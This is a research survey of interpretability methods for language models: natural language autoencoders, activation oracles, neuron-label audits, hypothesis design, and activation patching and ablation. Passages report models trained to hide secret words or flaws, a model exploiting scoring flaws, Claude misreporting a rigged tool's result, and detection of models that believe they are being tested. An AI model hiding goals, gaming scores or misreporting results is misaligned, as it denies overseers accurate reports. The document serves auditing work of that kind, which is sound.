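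Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly northeast, the description "east or west" is now enough for the reconstructor to choose east. Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful as ordinary ones on the multiple-choice tests. Between 61% and 73% of their claims were still unsupported, about 9 to 17 percentage points fewer than for the NLAs that the group trained in the standard way.

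### Private codes

False details can also become useful to the reconstructor. Dingeto trained small transformers on stories built from a template, so the correct description of every activation was known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her as being at a market with a mirror and said she would go on to paint. This description scored 0.94. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, whereas changing "Mia", the only correct detail, lowered it by 0.01.

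The verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code, in which certain false words helped to rebuild the activation. The clearest example is "paint", because the target model had not yet reached the part of the story that mentions an activity, so the activation could not have contained one. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. They mostly stopped working with a separately trained reconstructor, and the share of coded claims that the reconstructor depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The separate reconstructor still depended on true claims, so it was not simply worse.

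Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. Those tests would catch a code that relied on spelling or word order. They could miss one in which "market" stands for a forest, because the French word would still mean "market". A separately trained reconstructor is a better test for this kind of code. Dingeto saw the same pattern in Pythia-160M, which was trained on ordinary text. Without the added objective, the reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that the verbalizer named, but only 6% of the named words were in the text. The objective narrowed this gap from 42 percentage points to 33. In the released Qwen NLA, the reconstruction depends so little on specific claims that there is not much room for such codes.

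### Errors of activation oracles

A researcher can ask an activation oracle for the detail an NLA leaves out, but the answer is often too vague to test. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues questioned the released oracle for Qwen3-32B while that model worked on mathematics, physics and logic problems. A judge rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which would fit almost any unfinished calculation.

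The more specific answers were often made up. While the model was counting arrangements of plates, the oracle described it as considering the letters of the word "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned eggs laid by two hens.

A correct answer may not reveal much about the model's state either. The oracle was trained to identify words near the activation in around 600,000 of its million training examples, so it can recover the surrounding text and answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call *text inversion*. A person could answer from the transcript without using an oracle.

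They tested for this at points where the model stopped to reconsider its work. They changed the earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but left the tokens whose activations the oracle received unchanged. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, and in all eight its answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

On three other tasks the nearby text did not give the answer away, and the oracle did poorly on each:

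- **Predicting a number.** Before the model wrote the result of an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to say what it would be. It kept answering "10" and "12", even when the true results were −8369 and 138.
- **Noticing flattery.** The model sometimes changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference and then justified it without mentioning the user. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection 1, the oracle reached at most 0.60. A probe scored 0.77, though on the examples that had trained it.
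- **Noticing missing information.** The model read either a complete puzzle or one that lacked a necessary fact, followed by identical words. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete puzzles.

An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of a capable language model, so it can also answer from what it learned in training. Jakkli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could detect that Qwen3 was hiding information about subjects censored in China. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 trials with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. Nine trials are too few to show that activations made it worse, but it could clearly detect censorship without them. Its training had apparently loosened the censorship it inherited from Qwen3. The later paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends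 also running every such test without activations as a standard check.

The oracle did have access to something beyond the text. When the researchers added a very weak pirate direction to the model's activations, the model's reply about its day still looked normal, and a language model that read the reply detected nothing unusual. But the oracle's output mentioned the sea and a longing for adventure. Oracles may be better at detecting an added direction than at explaining a line of reasoning. If so, that could account for their good results on models fine-tuned to have a secret or a flaw, because fine-tuning may add a similar direction.

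Those good results also relied on access to the model before it was flawed, which an investigator may not have. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original model, then used them on versions with a flaw added later. In 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles on models that already had the flaw. One small model had a preference for Italian food, and another was fixated on military submarines. The Italian-food oracle usually missed a preference for Italian food, even in models that had acquired it through a different training method, but it found the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle trained on a clean model did. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. Results were similar for models trained to keep a secret word.

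Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the oracle learns to ignore anything present in all its training activations, because no correct answer depends on it. They describe their experiment as a worst case, since the models showed the flaw at full strength from the start of oracle training. The experiment is still relevant to ordinary audits, because a flaw that develops gradually or very early in training leaves no version of the model without the flaw to train an oracle on.

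NLAs may be less affected. One NLA started as a copy of a flawed Claude Haiku 3.5 model, and its explanations mentioned the scoring flaws that the model exploited. This is a single case, though, and the NLA worked at only one of two layers.

### The 2023 audit of neuron labels

Researchers had found similar problems in feature labels before NLAs or activation oracles existed. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored each label by how well it predicted its neuron's activation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied two tests to 300 labels from the top 0.6% by this score.

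The *observational mode* tested whether a neuron was active on everything its label described and on nothing else. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, should respond to "Thursday" but not to "Philadelphia". Only 64% of the examples that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the examples that activated a neuron fitted its label. Among these top labels, OpenAI's score barely correlated with the results (−0.1).

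The score could be high for a poor label because it used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might respond only to "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", and "2001" is rare enough that the five random passages almost certainly won't contain it. The label then gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years.

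In the *intervention mode*, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model used the neurons as their labels suggested. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran similar swaps on tasks such as naming a country's capital, converting units and changing a verb's tense. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by label had no more effect than swapping neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better.

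The swaps had a much larger effect when they used neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the relevant words. The swaps themselves therefore worked, and the layers contained suitable neurons that selecting by label had missed. But these effects needed hundreds of neurons at once, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron changed the answer. They concluded that single neurons are a poor unit for explanations.

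Much of the later work labels sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, sometimes using examples where the feature is weakly active or inactive, which should help prevent overly broad labels. The 2023 error rates describe single neurons in an old model and don't apply to these features, but the labels still need to be tested in both modes.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that better reconstruction would not solve this problem for NLAs. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The part about softening bad news then adds nothing to the score, and a writer could delete it or replace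 it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the new wording did change the reconstruction, the score would still measure how close the reconstruction came to the activation, not whether the claim about the model's purpose was true.

In the deletion experiment, false claims related to the text contributed more to reconstruction than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness. True claims about a text contribute most because they are usually the closest. The experiment included only claims about the text, so it did not test any claims about what an activation does.

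Editing a description can change the model's behaviour in the way the words predict, but researchers disagree about whether this shows that the description was right. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number while its instructions offered a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and turned the edit into a change to the activation, and the model then gave more odd numbers. They take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but they think it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer, since either could respond to the edit in the same way.

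The objection shows that a description can correspond to something the model uses. But the evidence came from changing the model and observing its behavior, so it does not support using the reconstruction score to test explanations. The two sides are close on this point, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend checking descriptions by other methods. Šekrst and Geld are more worried about cases that are hard to check, such as a model that hides its goals. They propose reporting claims about what an activation does separately from claims that identify it, and marking them as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test.

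Nobody knows how often explanations are wrong about what a model intended, believed or relied on, because there is no record to check them against. The error rates for NLAs in this section are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for claims about the model's processing, because those are harder to verify. This is a sensible precaution, but a claim is not more likely to be false because it is harder to check, and they acknowledge that the two rates may differ. Checking whether a description names the right Korean king does not show whether it is right that the model is planning a rhyme.

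## Turning an explanation into a testable hypothesis

A description from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) makes many claims, and most of those that Lek and colleagues checked had no support in the text. Researchers cannot test every claim, and the more they test, the more false ones will pass by chance. They therefore have to choose which claims to test and rewrite each one so that an experiment could contradict it.

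### Choosing which claims to test

To find signs that a claim is likely to be true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from the NLA's descriptions, sorted them by how specific they were, and judged whether each was true. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. A researcher following this pattern would keep "Korean court history" and drop the chronicle.

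The researchers also had a verbalizer describe the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, and counted how often each claim in the final description had appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, probably because neighbouring activations share most of their content, while a guess that fills a gap can vary between descriptions. But the same verbalizer writes all ten descriptions, so a guess it tends to make may recur too.

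The reconstruction score is less helpful. Deleting a true claim usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was noisy within individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. A probe may work better if the researcher has labelled examples of the claimed property. Dingeto found that a probe ranked a verbalizer's true claims above its false ones in a small model trained to keep certain words readable.

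These signs come from claims about the input text and may not hold for claims about what a model intends or relies on. *From Correlation to Cause*, a 2026 paper on sparse autoencoder features, suggests a more direct comparison. It rewords prompts while keeping the name a feature responds to, measures how steady the feature's activation stays, and compares this with the feature's causal effect.

The position where a claim first appears can also help distinguish two hypotheses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude misreported the result. A plan to deceive should have produced such mentions earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive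 the user.

Even a true description may not help with the causal part of a hypothesis. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by showing Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one question with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square and asked again. A judge then tried to tell, from an NLA description alone, whether the square had caused the mistake. The judge's results improved sharply over the first 100 training steps, but not with further training or with the changes to the NLA design that raised most of the other scores. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

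### Claims with and without a question

When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to English prompts, the NLA mentioned Russian without being asked about it. These mentions were better evidence than an activation oracle's "yes" to "Is the model thinking of Russian?" would have been, because that question already mentions Russian. How much better depends on how much more often each statement appears when it is true than when it is false. Suppose an NLA mentions Russian at 40% of the positions where the model represents it and 1% of those where it does not. A mention is then 40 times as likely when the model represents Russian. If an oracle answers yes 90% of the time when the model represents Russian and 60% of the time when it does not, a yes is only 1.5 times as likely when the model represents Russian. A false-yes rate of 60% is realistic for some questions, such as the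 one about missing information in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

Asking an oracle questions is still useful for properties that an NLA leaves out, but the oracle may miss something because of how a question is worded. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gave an oracle activations from 16 replies in which a model recommended walking instead of driving, including the tokens that stated the recommendation. The oracle answered correctly in 2 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" The paper recommends trying each wording on a case with a known answer before trusting a negative result. The 11 correct answers are not strong evidence by themselves, because random guessing between the two words would get at least 11 right about one time in ten.

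A larger experiment gives better evidence that listing the possible answers helps. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used models that had each learned to hint at one of 20 secret words without writing it. Each oracle received a model's activations but not its text. It either answered freely or scored all 20 words, in which case the researchers took the highest-scoring word as its answer. They ran 6,000 trials of each method on each oracle.

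| Target model | Free answers correct | Correct with 20 listed words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The list helps because generic words otherwise compete with the right one. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.95, "blue" 0.04, and the other 19 listed words 0.01 in total. Its free answer will almost always be "secret". With the list, each word's confidence is its share of the probability given to listed words:

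$$c(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the oracle assigns to word $a$, and the sum is over the 20 words. "Blue" now ranks first, with a confidence of 0.8.

The list also improved the oracle's confidence scores. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the oracle. For free-form answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question twenty times and using the share of the most common answer as the confidence. At the standard sampling setting, this gave the correct answer higher confidence 72% to 89% of the time. Bauer and colleagues use the same kind of agreement to filter out unreliable answers. Prompting the oracle to state its confidence was useless, and the oracle for Gemma-2-9B output "100" almost every time.

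In the secret-word experiment, the oracle received the same question and the same list of candidates for every secret word, so without activations it could be right only one time in twenty. Listing candidates therefore need not conflict with the advice to trust unrequested claims, even though a list also supplies ideas. A yes-or-no question about Russian lacks this safeguard unless the researcher also asks the same question about activations from unrelated prompts.

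In the experiment, the right word was also guaranteed to be on the list. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw can't count on that, and this method picks a candidate even when none is right. The auditor could collect candidates from NLA descriptions, add some known to be wrong, and have an oracle score them all.

Researchers can also discard claims that anyone could have made from the transcript alone. When *Current activation oracles are hard to use* asked an oracle why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, about 10% of the answers were correct and specific. Removing answers that a language model could give from the preceding text alone left about 5%.

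### Features that predict an outcome

Researchers can start with the behaviour they want to explain and look for sparse autoencoder features that predict it. They will turn a feature's label into the hypothesis, so the label must predict the behaviour too. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* that a label predicts the behaviour if it matches the feature closely enough.

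Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text fits the label. The outcome $Y$ lies between 0 and 1. The *separation score* measures how much the average outcome differs between texts with and without the feature:

$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

The score for the label, $S(\hat{Z})$, has the same form. The theorem limits how far apart the two scores can be:

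$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision}, \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

*Precision* is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and *recall* is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label.

For example, suppose a model replies in Russian to 50% of prompts that activate a feature and 10% of the others, so the feature's score is 0.4. If the label's precision and recall are both 0.9, and the feature and label are each absent from 95% of prompts, then $\delta$ is about 0.11, so the label's score must be at least 0.29.

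The guarantee disappears quickly when labels are poor. Huang and colleagues' 2023 audit of neuron labels found an average precision of 64% and an average recall of 50%. A label with those figures has a $\delta$ of at least 0.5, so it might not predict the Russian replies at all.

Movva and colleagues applied the idea to data about people, using features of whole texts to predict clicks on headlines, restaurant ratings and the party of a speaker in Congress. They selected the most predictive features, had GPT-4o label them, and tested the labels on held-out texts. Of 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods they tried.

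The theorem concerns prediction and does not show that a feature causes anything. One hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks. The website had shown readers one of two headlines at random, so a difference in clicks must come from the headlines. But two headlines can differ in many ways, and surprise may not be the difference that mattered. Similarly, a feature that predicts Russian replies may have no effect on them. Gradient-based estimates can help identify features that do have an effect, but the researcher still needs an intervention to confirm the effect.

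### Why Claude replied in Russian

The Russian replies show how far researchers can develop a hypothesis with only one causal test. Anthropic first described these replies in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model. An early version of the model replied in Russian to a prompt that began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka". The obvious guess is that the word "vodka" caused the model to reply in Russian.

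The descriptions suggested otherwise. At the word "next", the tool's description was that "the text opens with Russian", and at "sitting" it was that the message was in broken English and probably translated from Russian. (The system card calls this tool an activation oracle, but it generated free-form descriptions without being asked a question, as an NLA does.) A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at "next" cannot depend on a later word. The whole prompt is in English, so the claim that it opens with Russian is false, but a researcher who rejected every description containing an error would have missed the clue.

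The researchers then searched for language names in the descriptions from five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each transcript, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, long before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The NLA's mentions of foreign languages were therefore not just random. But because the model switched languages in all five transcripts, they do not show how often the same mentions appear when it replies in English.

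This evidence was only corroboration, because nobody had changed anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran a causal test by replacing "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian, so its choice of language did not depend on the word "vodka". The edit did not show which other words mattered, or whether the model's representation of Russian had any effect.

The mentions were persistent and began before any plausible cue, so the researchers suspected a fault in training. They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for slight traces of another language and answer in that language. The researchers later found training data matching this description.

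Finding the faulty data strongly supports the guess, which was specific and could easily have been wrong. But faulty data can exist without causing the switching. A causal test would require retraining the model without the faulty pairs and checking whether the switching stopped, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report one. Finding the data may still be enough for a developer, because faulty data is worth correcting anyway.

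### Writing the hypothesis

One claim in this account remains untested, namely that the model replied in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker. "The model thinks the user is Russian" is too vague to test, because it does not specify where this belief is or what would change without it. A testable version could look like this:

| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Variable | The strength of a direction associated with Russian |
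| Layer and position | A chosen middle layer, from "next" to the end of the prompt |
| Intervention | Remove the direction, or replace it with one for Korean |
| Predicted change | Fewer replies in Russian after removal; more in Korean after replacement |
| Rival explanations | The direction has no effect on the reply; any disturbance of this size would stop the Russian replies |
| Refuting result | Removal leaves the share of Russian replies unchanged, or lowers it no more than removing a random direction does |

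*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* similarly requires a claim about what a state does to have an observable consequence that would not occur if the claim were false. The paper also uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone discovers a hypothesis and what justifies believing it. A claim's recurrence, or the absence of a leading question, can justify testing it before other claims, but neither counts as passing the test.

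Rival explanations need the most thought, because a test is informative only if they predict a different result from the hypothesis. The direction in the table might represent the language of the coming reply rather than a belief about the user, and removing it would still reduce the Russian replies. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could add the direction to a neutral prompt, tell the model to reply in English, and ask it to guess where the user grew up. If the direction represents a belief about the user, the model should guess Russia more often.

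*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* finds this problem in the evidence that NLAs detect when a model believes it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic, the NLA descriptions mentioned testing less often or just as often. But a state that represents only how artificial a prompt looks could produce the same result.

The result that would refute the hypothesis needs a threshold, set before the experiment. Suppose the unedited model replies in Russian in 60 of 100 samples. The researcher might decide that the hypothesis fails unless removing the direction brings this count below 30 and removing a random direction leaves it above 50. Without such a threshold, the researcher could count a drop to 52 as support for the hypothesis.

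Naming the layer and position also limits what a failed test can refute. For the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, rebuilt the activation from it, and substituted the result for the original activation at the line break. The rhyme did not change in Claude Opus 4.6, but the same procedure consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when applied at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The Opus result is evidence against a plan stored at the tested layer and position in a form the replacement could alter, but the model may still have planned its rhyme elsewhere.

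## Testing by replacing or removing activations

Once a hypothesis specifies a layer, a position and an expected change, a researcher can test it by overwriting the activation there and running the rest of the network. The new value can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the activation from one other prompt. Each choice tests a slightly different claim, so the same component can look essential with one replacement value and irrelevant with another.

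### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find where the network represents the landmark, a researcher runs it three times:

1. Run the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save the activations.
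2. Run a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the clean run, and let the later layers compute from it.

The researcher then needs to measure how far the answer has moved from "Paris" to "Rome". Researchers commonly use the difference between the two words' *logits*, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this difference is often more informative than the probability of a single word. A patch that only made the network more certain that a city comes next would raise both logits and leave the difference roughly unchanged.

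Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The patching score is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.75$$

so this one activation restored three quarters of the difference between the prompts. All three runs have to use the same measure. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which applies this score to models counting the letters in a word, scores even the corrupted run against the clean prompt's correct answer.

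The score is the activation's indirect effect as a share of the total effect of changing the prompt. A score of 1 means the activation carries the whole effect, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls complete mediation. The score can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots the clean answer, or fall below 0 if it pushes the network the wrong way. It is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If the gap between them is 0.1, a chance fluctuation of 0.05 would look like half of the effect.

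Copying an activation also requires a matching position in both prompts. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examined how models handle damaged text. It patched only the prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because deleting or inserting words changed the number of tokens and the positions no longer lined up.

When nobody knows which activation matters, researchers repeat the third run for many layers and positions and look for high scores. Ma and Rui did this for rhyming couplets, one layer at a time. In one swap, they replaced an activation from a first line ending in "bliss" with one from a line ending in "joy", and the model wrote "until they all became a toy". On a scale where 1 means that every line takes the new rhyme, swapping the most effective layer at the last word scored 0.54 in Qwen3-8B and 0.74 in Qwen3-32B. Swapping every layer at that position in Qwen3-32B had given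 76%, so swapping one layer was nearly as effective. Later layers at the same position start from the altered activation, which may be why swapping them as well adds little.

The best layer in a sweep is likely to look better than it is, because the researcher picks it after seeing the results. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) avoided this by choosing its layers on 128 questions from one benchmark and testing them on 512 questions from another. It also checked its code by replacing activations with themselves, which should change nothing, and adjusted its results for the effect of random changes of the same size.

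### Restoring and disrupting behaviour

The Colosseum test copies clean activations into a corrupted run to see which of them restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *denoising*, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In what they call *noising*, a researcher copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see which of them break the answer. This tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the behaviour.

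The two can give opposite answers about the same component. In this example, the output depends on two components, A and B:

| Arrangement | Restore A alone | Disrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| The output needs both A and B | The answer stays wrong, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| Either A or B is enough | The answer returns | The answer survives, because B is still clean |

Researchers would miss A in the top row if they only restored activations, and in the bottom row if they only disrupted them. The case in the bottom row occurs in real networks, where a spare attention head may take over from a disrupted one.

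A successful restoration can also make a mechanism look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's clean output. Restoring only the head does not, because the second word is still random. Disrupting either one on the clean prompt stops the network from predicting "Prize", so only the disruption test shows that the head is involved.

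### How the corrupted prompt sets the question

A patch can reveal only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. With the Colosseum, each change to the prompt therefore locates something different:

| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Which landmark the prompt mentions |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | Which language the prompt is in |
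| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Which fact about the landmark the prompt requests |

A low score may therefore mean that a component is unimportant, or that the prompts did not vary the information it handles. Changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of" would reveal components that represent the person, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for finding components. To confirm a complete mechanism, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the mechanism is supposed to handle.

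Claude replied in Russian to both the vodka prompt and the version with champagne, so although they look like a natural pair, there is no difference in language for a patch to restore. A version in fluent, idiomatic English would be a better corrupted prompt, provided that Claude answered it in English.

Some early experiments made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the word representations. If the noise is slightly too weak, the model can still recover the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the corruption method and the choice of measure can both change a researcher's conclusions. It recommends replacing words with other words instead of adding noise.

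Even with well-chosen prompts, a patch might favour the predicted answer everywhere, including in prompts where the hypothesis predicts no effect. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested for this. It copied an activation from a prompt that spelled out a practical constraint into two other prompts, one where the constraint applied and one that lacked it. The test passed only if the patch raised the right answer's log-probability, relative to the tempting wrong answer, by more than 1 in the first prompt and shifted it by no more than 1 in the second. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 2.7. The researchers fixed this threshold in advance and also tried activations from mismatched scenarios as a control.

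### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of supplying a chosen alternative. It resembles lesion studies, where neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the abilities lost when it is damaged. The researcher still has to choose a value to put in the component's place, and Mueller and colleagues point out that this choice strongly affects which components appear important.

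For example, suppose a component outputs 11 when the prompt is a question and 9 when it is not, and both are equally common. Here is what each kind of ablation would do to it:

| Replacement | New value | Effect on the component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes the information about questions and also the constant 10 |
| Mean | 10 | Keeps the constant but removes all variation |
| Resampled | 9 or 11, from a random prompt | Keeps the usual values but breaks their link to this prompt |

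Zero ablation treats zero as a neutral value, although later components may depend on the constant 10. If the network then fails, the failure provides little evidence about questions. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the average may be a value the component never produces, as in this example. Both methods may give later layers activations unlike any they received in training. *Resample ablation* uses values the component does produce, but those values may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the prompt.

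*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that resampling is closest to what researchers usually mean when they call a component irrelevant. They mean that its output contains no information about the current prompt that the behaviour depends on, and rarely that the network would work with the component deleted. However, resampling would make the output of the component in the example indicate the wrong kind of sentence half of the time, so a drop in performance could come from false information as well as from missing information.

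Zero and mean ablation are still convenient when no suitable second prompt exists. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, normally builds its patching pairs from a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. It offers zero ablation when there is no such pair, but warns that setting a component to zero necessarily gives the network an unnatural input.

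Ablation can test whether a network uses a component or a concept, but not how the network uses it. The Russian direction would therefore need further tests even if removing it stopped the Russian replies.

### Path patching

Patching a component changes everything later in the network that reads its output. Suppose patching an attention head, A, changes the answer. A might affect the answer through a later component, B, or it might affect the answer directly, while B reads A's output only to strengthen or weaken the result. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these two cases.

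*Path patching* tests the connection from A to B:

1. Run the original prompt and save all the activations.
2. Run a second prompt and save the output of A.
3. Run the original prompt with A's output from the second prompt, while holding the other components between A and B at their original values. Record what B now produces.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with A back to normal and only B set to the recorded value.

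If the answer changes in the last run, the change came through the connection from A to B. If researchers let the other components change in the third run, the test also includes indirect routes from A to B.

In the imagined Nobel network, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". The connection from the head to the neuron doesn't have to be restored separately, because the head now sends the right output. But if the researcher instead disrupts every connection except the ones the mechanism needs, all three have to stay intact, so counting only the restored connections can underestimate the size of the mechanism.

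Path patching soon takes a lot of compute because the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A thousand components in sequence would have nearly 500,000 possible connections. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with whole residual-stream activations, moving on to smaller components, and testing paths last.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

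Patching can also test a hypothesis about the steps of a calculation. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a particular hidden state, and then adds the third.

On the input [1, 3, 5], the network outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6], the state should hold 4 + 5 = 9. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher copies that state into the run on [1, 3, 5]. If the hypothesis is right, the network adds the copied 9 to 5, the third number in [1, 3, 5], and outputs 14.

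The prediction is useful because 14 is not the correct sum for either input, and several rival explanations predict other outputs. If the network does not use the state, the output should stay at 9. If the state holds the complete sum, the output should become 15, and if it holds only the first number, the output should be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. Checking only whether the output changed would not distinguish the last two possibilities from the hypothesis.

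One correct prediction is not conclusive, so the researcher repeats the swap with other inputs. The share of swaps in which the network gives the predicted output is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If the network matches the simple calculation on every swap, the calculation is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that it leaves out most of the network's details but still predicts what happens when someone changes one of the steps.

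Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check completely. A network receives two pairs of shapes and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or both contain different ones. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Each intermediate step can be tested with 6,561 combinations of an original input and a second input that supplies the new value, and changing both steps together gives 531,441 combinations. The researchers built a network by hand to follow the proposed steps, and it behaved as predicted in every case.

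A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have imperfect interchange intervention accuracy, because it computes the answers differently from the hypothesized algorithm. Correct answers alone therefore don't establish that the network uses that algorithm.

In a large language model, it is hard to decide which activation to compare with which step. A step may correspond to a layer, a few neurons or a direction spread over many numbers, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. The Stanford AI Lab suggests using probes and gradient-based methods to find likely candidates. An explanation derived from the network's internals can also help find candidates if it suggests both a step and where to look for it.

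### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about a mechanism also implies that many things do not matter. *Causal scrubbing* tests all of these implications at once by replacing everything the hypothesis treats as interchangeable, then measuring how much of the network's performance remains.

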